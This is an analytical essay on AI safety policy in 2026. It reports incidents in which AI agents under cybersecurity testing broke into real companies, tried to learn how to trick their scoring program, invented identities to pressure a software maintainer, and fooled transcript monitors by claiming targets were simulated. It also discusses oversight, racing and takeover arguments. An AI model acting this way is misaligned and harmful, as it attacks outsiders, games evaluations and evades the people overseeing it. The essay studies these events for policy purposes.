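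The agents had found a way to get the flags within hours, but they thought the scoring program might reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI's choice of tasks made this more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what that meant and let the tests resume.

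OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI has worked on its monitoring since the attack and knew what to look for.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

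Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that these repairs will work. Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, and Greenblatt adds that the agreement excluded the safeguards and the planned remedies. METR has since called for independent investigations that would also assess whether a developer's remedies address the root causes. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

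### Anthropic, Meta and a tester they shared

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises from an outside firm, Irregular. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but someone had left access open by mistake.

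In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security company. It used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

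In July Anthropic found that last case somewhat reassuring, because the newest of the three models had behaved best. It also thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. In September it withdrew much of this assessment. When researchers restarted the research model from points in the same run, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

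The September account added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of US Rep. Casar had already complained in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the earlier three. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. It has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

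Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July with internet access deliberately switched on. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

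Meta had a similar incident at Irregular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* identifies the model as Muse Spark and reports that it changed part of that company's internal environment. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

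Anthropic and Meta are competitors, but both relied on the same outside firm to keep their tests sealed. An error or improvement by one tester can therefore affect several developers at once.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, tell the model what it must not touch, and run a live monitor that can end the test. Anthropic also paused its hacking tests until it had installed a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

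METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for at least eight weeks and may question employees about confidential matters. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as staff do. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

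### Were the tests worth the harm?

The known harm was stolen data and credentials, some deleted records, and a great deal of work for security staff at several organisations. The developers learned that their models would attack strangers to pass a test, which ordinary checks had not shown. They tightened their rules and paused some training. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It is better to discover such abilities in a test than from a criminal, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

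The tests probably did more good than harm compared with releasing the models untested, but the developers could have run the same tests with better containment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment, and OpenAI already had the monitoring software it needed. Most of the harm could have been avoided without losing the benefit, as with the streetcar's running boards.

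A sealed test can show that a model is able to break into a company, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the model would do so if it knew the company was real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how they would treat a real target, and testing them on one would be unethical.

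### People as the safeguard

Lawmakers often try to make an automated system safe by putting a person in charge of it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for credit. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

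Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. People often accept bad advice and also overrule good advice. Green also argued that requiring oversight can legitimise a system that nobody should be using. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

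Overseers can even make a system worse. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong (the figures are invented). An official corrects 40 of the errors but also overturns 5 percent of the 900 sound decisions, which adds 45 new errors. That leaves 105 wrong decisions, so the review has backfired, with an offset of about 113 percent (45 new errors against 40 corrections). An official who overturned only 1 percent of the sound decisions would leave 69 errors. Either official would satisfy a law that only requires a person to be present.

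Training helps less than one might hope. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan took a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, and the doctors given sound advice averaged 85 percent. The gap somewhat overstates automation bias, because sound advice probably raised the second group's scores above what they would have been with no advice.

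Emely Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 28 pathology experts for an estimate before showing them the AI system's advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but 7 percent of the time they gave up a correct estimate for the system's wrong one. Neither experiment involved the kind of official the AI Act's drafters had in mind, who may review hundreds of cases a week.

AI companies have had similar trouble with their own reviewers. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as those a model can pass by cheating, and a person decides whether each warning is right. By spring 2026 staff were creating tasks faster than anyone could check them. In April Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of the tasks in use. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty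 tasks in training for longer.

Another AI system isn't necessarily a more sceptical reviewer. Anthropic tested new AI monitors, which read transcripts after the event, on its own incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and would let the public review the evidence. This is a stronger proposal than dropping human oversight, since somebody must still be able to stop a system that is plainly going wrong. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the activity should stop if a reviewer is slow or unsure. That helps with a different weakness, seen in early July, when the tests resumed because nobody understood the warnings well enough to object.

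### Safe enough to release

Safety measures can also change what developers are willing to do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" as one way that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, could increase risk. In this valley, the work has made a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but the system is still too dangerous for everyone else.

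Suppose that releasing a system is worth 10 units to its developer and 30 to society as a whole, including the developer, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 for the developer and 1,000 for society (again, the figures are invented).

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 | −370 | No |
| 10% | 5 | −70 | Yes |
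| 1% | 9.5 | 20 | Yes |

At a risk of 40 percent, the developer does not release the system and nobody is harmed. If safety work cuts the risk to 10 percent, the system is four times safer, but society is worse off because the developer now releases it. In the valley between 20 and 3 percent, release benefits the developer but not society, because the developer bears only a small share of the loss. A regulator could remove the valley by refusing to license any system with a risk above 3 percent, at least if it could measure the risk.

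Trammell's model gives a similar warning about a developer who chooses how capable to make a system, not just whether to release it.

The other danger is a false sense of security, which arises only when people make a mistake. They may think a system is safer than it is, as when human judges believed a robot hand had grasped an object when it had only moved between the object and the camera. Or they may expect a method that works well on today's systems to work on much more capable ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 without fully training away its obvious misbehaviour, which alarmed people without doing much harm. Developers may also do safety work mainly for show.

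Some of the incidents of 2026 involved misplaced confidence of this kind. Anthropic gave a reassuring account in July, but about six weeks later, in August, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anyone who had read about the filters could reasonably have assumed they were on. These cases show that people overestimated the protection they had, but not that anyone took greater risks as a result.

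Guest and colleagues expect that outside audits, licensing and the ability to withdraw a released system can keep both problems in check, and that alignment work is then highly beneficial.

### Racing against a rival

In Guest and colleagues' example, the developer decides alone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people choose when they have a competitor. The researchers paired volunteers online, each playing a company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

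A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

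Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher after a rival's Unsafe choice than after a Safe one. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title.

The evidence for that last effect is weak. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead in one version of the analysis, a barely statistically significant result (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han present these results as exploratory and caution against interpreting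 them causally.

The rules of the game also encourage risk-taking. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who plays Unsafe once wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Real companies seldom gain so much from so small a lead. They also have to consider regulators and their reputations, and their mistakes can hurt people outside the race, which couldn't happen in the game. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

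### What the companies did

Anthropic's written policy fits the experiment fairly well. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its caution therefore depends partly on how far ahead it is. The company replaced the promise with risk reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

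Six months later, after the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models anyway. The pause lasted several weeks, and some of that work was still on hold at the end of August. Nolan (2026) notes that OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, at what it called significant cost, and restarted it on 28 August. Neither company waited for the other to agree, which is evidence against the idea that competition always stops companies from acting cautiously.

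OpenAI paused again in September, halting training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised.

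All of these pauses followed a visible failure. They show that companies respond to harm, but they are weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a warning that nobody outside the company could see. OpenAI's staff had such a warning in late May, and the tests continued until July.

The shelved release also makes the dangerous valley more plausible. The objection to Trammell's model, that developers had little caution to abandon, is weaker than it was in 2024. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was holding back a finished model and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Progress on safety will therefore lead directly to the use of more capable systems. That may well be a good exchange, but OpenAI decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough, and a mistake would also harm other people.

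## Whether AI can be made safe step by step

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, because it worried about misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains that the company then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. If AGI arrived that way, the only way to practise for it would be to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it thinks people can learn to make the next one safe by using the current one. It calls this policy iterative deployment.

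This is Popper's argument for small steps, with two additions. Users find faults that a company's testers miss, and society gets time to adapt to each system before a stronger one arrives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model that could work alone for long periods, in which the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

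The example supports releasing a model to a few people who can stop it, which is a much smaller step than a public release. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during unmonitored tests.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He had worked on GPT-2 and said its release had also been gradual, with lessons shared at each stage. How that release is judged affects who has the burden of proof. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, critics should have to show that a model is dangerous before its developer slows down, but if it was a sensible first step, the developer should have to show that each release is safe enough. OpenAI's older statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* leaned towards caution, saying that the company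 would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

Google DeepMind relies less on trial and error. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy for most risks, in which developers release a system in stages and repair the harms that appear. They warn that rules made too early can do more harm than good. But they exclude severe harms, those that would significantly harm humanity, because developers cannot safely wait for one to happen. Likewise, before Manhattan Project scientists set off a nuclear bomb, they had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. For these harms, DeepMind plans to test for dangerous abilities in advance, restrict who can use them, and watch its own models as an employer might watch an untrustworthy employee.

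Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society doesn't need drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. Electricity, for example, did little to raise American productivity until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station.

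People adopt AI even more slowly for risky work, because mistakes there have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own checks but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep adoption slow, which leaves time for repairs.

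They also want most of the repairs made outside the model, an approach they call resilience. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but the recipient's mail filter can check for suspicious patterns.

Each of these arguments depends on assumptions about how AI will develop.

| | Speed of progress | Warning signs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each system resembles the last | Using this system reveals the next one's problems | The company can pause or withdraw a model |
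| Google DeepMind | Ability rises smoothly with computing power, data and research, though perhaps very fast | Tests reveal a dangerous ability before it does severe harm | Developers can repair ordinary errors but must prevent severe ones |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Risky work takes decades to adopt AI | Bad systems fail in minor jobs first | A society that prepares can absorb them |

### Do the assumptions hold?

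People who expect fast change think highly capable systems could remove the obstacles to their own adoption, for example by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts this view with that of people who expect slower change because of regulation, liability and the time organisations take to adapt. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will resemble past technologies. The objection is right, because both sides expect the early effects to be gradual.

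AI could also speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues use a simple model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here A is how efficient the software is, λ is how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β is how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, so economists look at the ratio r = λ/β. They estimate r at 0.83 for chess programs. At that value, with λ = 1, if the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months, the next three would take about 14, 16 and 18 months. If r were 2, they would take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months.

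For several other kinds of software, the middle estimate is above 1, but the data are too sparse to be sure. The model's projected progress is too fast because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and too slow because it assumes nobody buys more computers.

DeepMind assumes that AI's abilities will rise smoothly with research effort, not with time, so its assumption could hold even if progress is very fast. But its staff might then have only weeks to make a repair that now takes months. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to do more and more of the safety work. However, an automated researcher can produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices.

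The record on warning signs is mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes 2025 exercises in which participants dealt with an imagined loss of control at an AI company. In these exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Exercises are weak evidence, but real events in 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI let its tests continue after staff had seen warning signs, and Anthropic overlooked its January incident for months.

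The July incidents also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They say most of the risk comes from using AI, not from developing it, and that nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself in smaller ones. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was still testing them, before anyone had trusted them with anything. But Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intruder, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

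Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. Their argument about misuse depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. As a precedent, they cite software that searches for security flaws, which has outperformed people for years and is free to anyone, but has mostly helped defenders. They still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, because many are poorly defended.

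### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think step-by-step repair will fail once AI is strong enough to overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers can experiment on weaker systems as often as they like, but what they learn has to work the first time on a system that strong, because nobody would be left to repair a failure. It also has to work in conditions they have never tested. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can seldom repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of more capable AI worldwide.

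*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result. OpenAI treats the same uncertainty about the outcome as a reason to continue and learn along the way.

This argument can hold even if AI progress is smooth. A river can rise an inch an hour and still go over a levee all at once. Likewise, a slightly more capable AI system might succeed where the previous one would have failed.

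Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a better reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers may have to get the critical attempt right the first time, but argues that they can still learn beforehand. Researchers can provoke deception and sabotage in weaker models and see which repairs still work as the models improve, and they have been doing so with some success. Weaker systems may also try to take control and fail, which would alarm people while there was still time to act. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a capable enough system would behave well until it was strong enough to take control. Models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes this answer harder to dismiss.

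Whether AI can be made safe step by step depends heavily on whether the risk falls or rises from one model to the next. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster nobody can recover from (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one disaster is then 18 percent. If the lessons from each model halve the risk of the next, the total is only about 2 percent. But if the first model's risk is 0.1 percent and the risk doubles each time, the total reaches about 72 percent after just ten models. Even then, the first five models have a 97 percent chance of causing no disaster, so a good record so far is weak evidence of whether the risk is falling, steady or rising.

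Nobody knows how large the risk from AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and that there is no record of similar events to check them against. They conclude that governments shouldn't base restrictions on these estimates and should choose policies that help no matter whose estimate is right. Their argument is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it doesn't show that the risk is small enough to accept.

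### Hazards outside the model

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has a different objection, which also applies to current systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses ideas from system safety to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts. He thinks the report treats safety as the reliability of a model's answers. Pilots can fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they get new measurements in flight and train for surprises. And a facial recognition system can work perfectly while its owner uses it to persecute people.

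Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. System safety starts from the harms that could occur where people will use a system, but a general-purpose model has no particular place of use, so nobody can list all the harms it might cause. The model's developers also can't fully explain how it works, and software is so easy to alter that companies tend to patch a fault instead of redesigning the system that produced it. Where mistakes are dangerous, he thinks a simpler model with a narrower purpose will often be the logical choice.

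Dobbe is right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use. But a hospital could still show that one is safe for summarising letters that a doctor then checks. So it is contradictory to call the model safe by itself, but not to use it safely. Dobbe comes close to saying this himself when he answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe.

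Kroll and colleagues give an example of a hazard that patching a model would miss. An American health system used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, and its developers used the cost of past treatment as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, and making it better at predicting cost would not have helped.

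They recommend giving critics a recognised role in development, but warn that an "official dissident" with no power may only make a project look well examined. An organisation has to agree beforehand that certain objections will stop the work. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is roughly such an agreement.

Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk "from AI" when it draws attention away from the organisations around a model. The incidents of 2026 partly support them, since someone had left internet access open and nobody was monitoring the tests. A better organisation would have contained the attacks, but the model mattered too. When Anthropic replayed one test from the same point, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models did, so a better model would seldom have attacked at all.

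### Building something other than an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired the report that Dobbe criticises, wants developers to change the design instead of repairing it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions using those theories, weighted by their probability. The system could forecast a 30 percent chance that a drug works, for example, but it would have no goals of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to raise their scores, and a system without goals would not have that reason to cheat.

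Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guard for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

But people can easily turn a system that answers questions into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve their aim, carrying that action out, reporting what happened and asking again. Customers also want AI that does the work for them, so a company that sells only forecasts may lose business. For this reason, Dung and Mai thought cost could defeat the idea. The guard avoids part of this problem because companies could keep their agents. But it would have to interpret an agent's plans well enough to detect the danger in them, and a design on paper can't show that it would.

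### Slowing down so that repairs can keep up

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter also asks for slower progress so that repairs can keep up.

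Suppose a company builds a stronger model every four months and takes seven months to notice a serious fault, as Anthropic did with its January incident. It will build the next model before it notices the fault, and may train the same fault into it. If it built a model every eight months, it could notice the fault before building the next one. Slower progress would also ease Collingridge's dilemma, because fewer businesses would depend on a model by the time anyone discovered the harm.

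The extra time helps only if people use it for repairs and rivals slow down too. Shah and colleagues warn that one company's restraint may achieve little if a careless competitor races ahead. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves either, since a company could give them every document they asked for and still build its next model as fast as it can.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could enforce much more. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license models and perhaps control what researchers publish. These limits would also leave fewer companies in charge of AI and keep useful tools from people who defend against attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the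 money on resilience.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. A delay of a few months is a poor defence if nobody uses it, but it could give hospitals and power companies enough time to repair the flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders that time. Yudkowsky and Soares need far more than a few months, and the objection about enforcement is much stronger against them.

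### Facial recognition: repair or ban?

Engineers have fixed many of the faults in facial recognition, but some governments have banned uses of it anyway. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

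The companies quickly released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit, added two companies, and published the results in 2019.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | | 31.4% |
| Kairos | | 22.5% |

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved a lot, while the two they hadn't named still had error rates in the range where the others started. This suggests that public measurement by outsiders caused much of the repair.

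One way to reduce such errors is to train on more varied faces, but two attempts to collect them invaded the privacy of some of the darker-skinned people they were meant to treat more fairly. In 2019 IBM released a collection of about a million photographs from Flickr for this purpose, and NBC News reported that the people in them hadn't consented. Later that year the New York Daily News reported that contractors for Google had offered homeless people with dark skin $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned, sometimes without telling them why. Google suspended the project.

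A more accurate system may also do more harm because people use it more. If police scan 10,000 faces a year with one false alert per 1,000, they get 10 false alerts. If the system becomes ten times as accurate and they therefore scan a million faces, they get 100. This hasn't happened in London so far. Police there reported scanning over three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025, with 962 arrests and only ten false alerts, although eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Most of the remaining harm is to the privacy of the millions of people scanned.

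Other police systems still make many errors. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the program that police use to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had earlier reduced this bias by making the program stricter, but reversed the change because it made the program less useful to them. The share of searches that gave a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

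Better software can't remove the surveillance, because the harm and the benefit come from the same ability. A camera that can pick out a suspect in a crowd can also identify everyone at a protest, and improving it makes it better at both. This is one of the cases where Ellul's inseparability claim seems right, so people who object to the surveillance have to limit the technology's use.

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Since February 2025 the EU has banned police from using it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. The EU also bans building databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet. Such bans don't always last, and New Orleans and Virginia both weakened theirs in 2022. But they address a harm that the audits didn't measure, so a government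 can reasonably demand more accurate software and forbid some of its uses.

### AI against the five conditions

Successful repairs to earlier technologies suggest five conditions to check. AI meets most of them for everyday harms but hardly any for irreversible ones.

| Condition | Everyday harms, such as flattery or biased errors | Irreversible harms, such as a permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
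| Independent measurement | Mostly | Barely |
| Fast feedback | Often | No |
| Reversible mistakes | Usually | No |
| Good substitute | Usually | Unproven |
| Rule for all | Partly | No |

Outsiders can measure many everyday faults by asking a model questions, much as Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis systems with photographs. Some harms are harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually connect a crash to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute how the products have affected people. To measure the risk of an irreversible failure, outsiders need much deeper access to a company, which METR is only beginning to get, and tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

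Feedback on everyday harms can be very fast. OpenAI saw within three days that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. An irreversible failure gives no useful feedback, so people have to track an earlier indicator, as governments tracked ozone-destroying gases instead of waiting to see changes in the ozone layer itself. Chemists knew how those gases destroyed ozone. But while AI researchers can count how often a model tries to sabotage a test, nobody has a comparable theory of how that number relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

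A company can withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. Releasing a model for download is therefore a much larger step than selling access to it, even if the model is the same.

A model with an everyday fault can usually be replaced by its previous version or a better-trained one, and customers barely notice the change. For the gravest risks, the possible substitutes are narrower systems like those Dobbe prefers, or Bengio's Scientist AI. Narrow systems exist and work well, but they don't do everything people want from general ones. In this respect AI is more like cigarettes than refrigerators, because the safer product lacks some of what customers are paying for.

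Binding rules have stopped companies from competing at the expense of safety before. Narayanan and Kapoor list American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation, where companies did this until regulation made them bear the cost. They also note that Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, fell behind partly because it lost its licence. The EU's AI Act could have a similar effect on everyday harms, although its main duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply. But no rule makes every developer in the world slow down or keep a dangerous model private. Such a rule would have to cover nearly all developers, because one failure could harm everybody.

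### Where the comparison with earlier technologies breaks

The organisations that build AI fail in familiar ways. They race their competitors, design products to pass tests and overlook warnings. The history of aircraft, cars and power stations is therefore a good guide to managing these organisations, and to dealing with faults that show up quickly and cause harm to people that can be put right.

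AI differs from earlier technologies because a model can learn to recognise a test and respond to it without anyone intending this. A refrigerant has the same effect on ozone whether or not anyone is measuring it. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory, but only because engineers had written software to detect the test. When an AI model behaves differently in a test, investigators can't count on finding a programmer or an instruction that explains why.

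Unlike refrigerants or aeroplanes, AI can also help with its own repair. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers have already reduced some well-understood faults within days. This could let repairs keep pace with even very fast progress, if people can check the work. But the same skills help companies build stronger models, and companies can measure a model's capability more easily than its safety.
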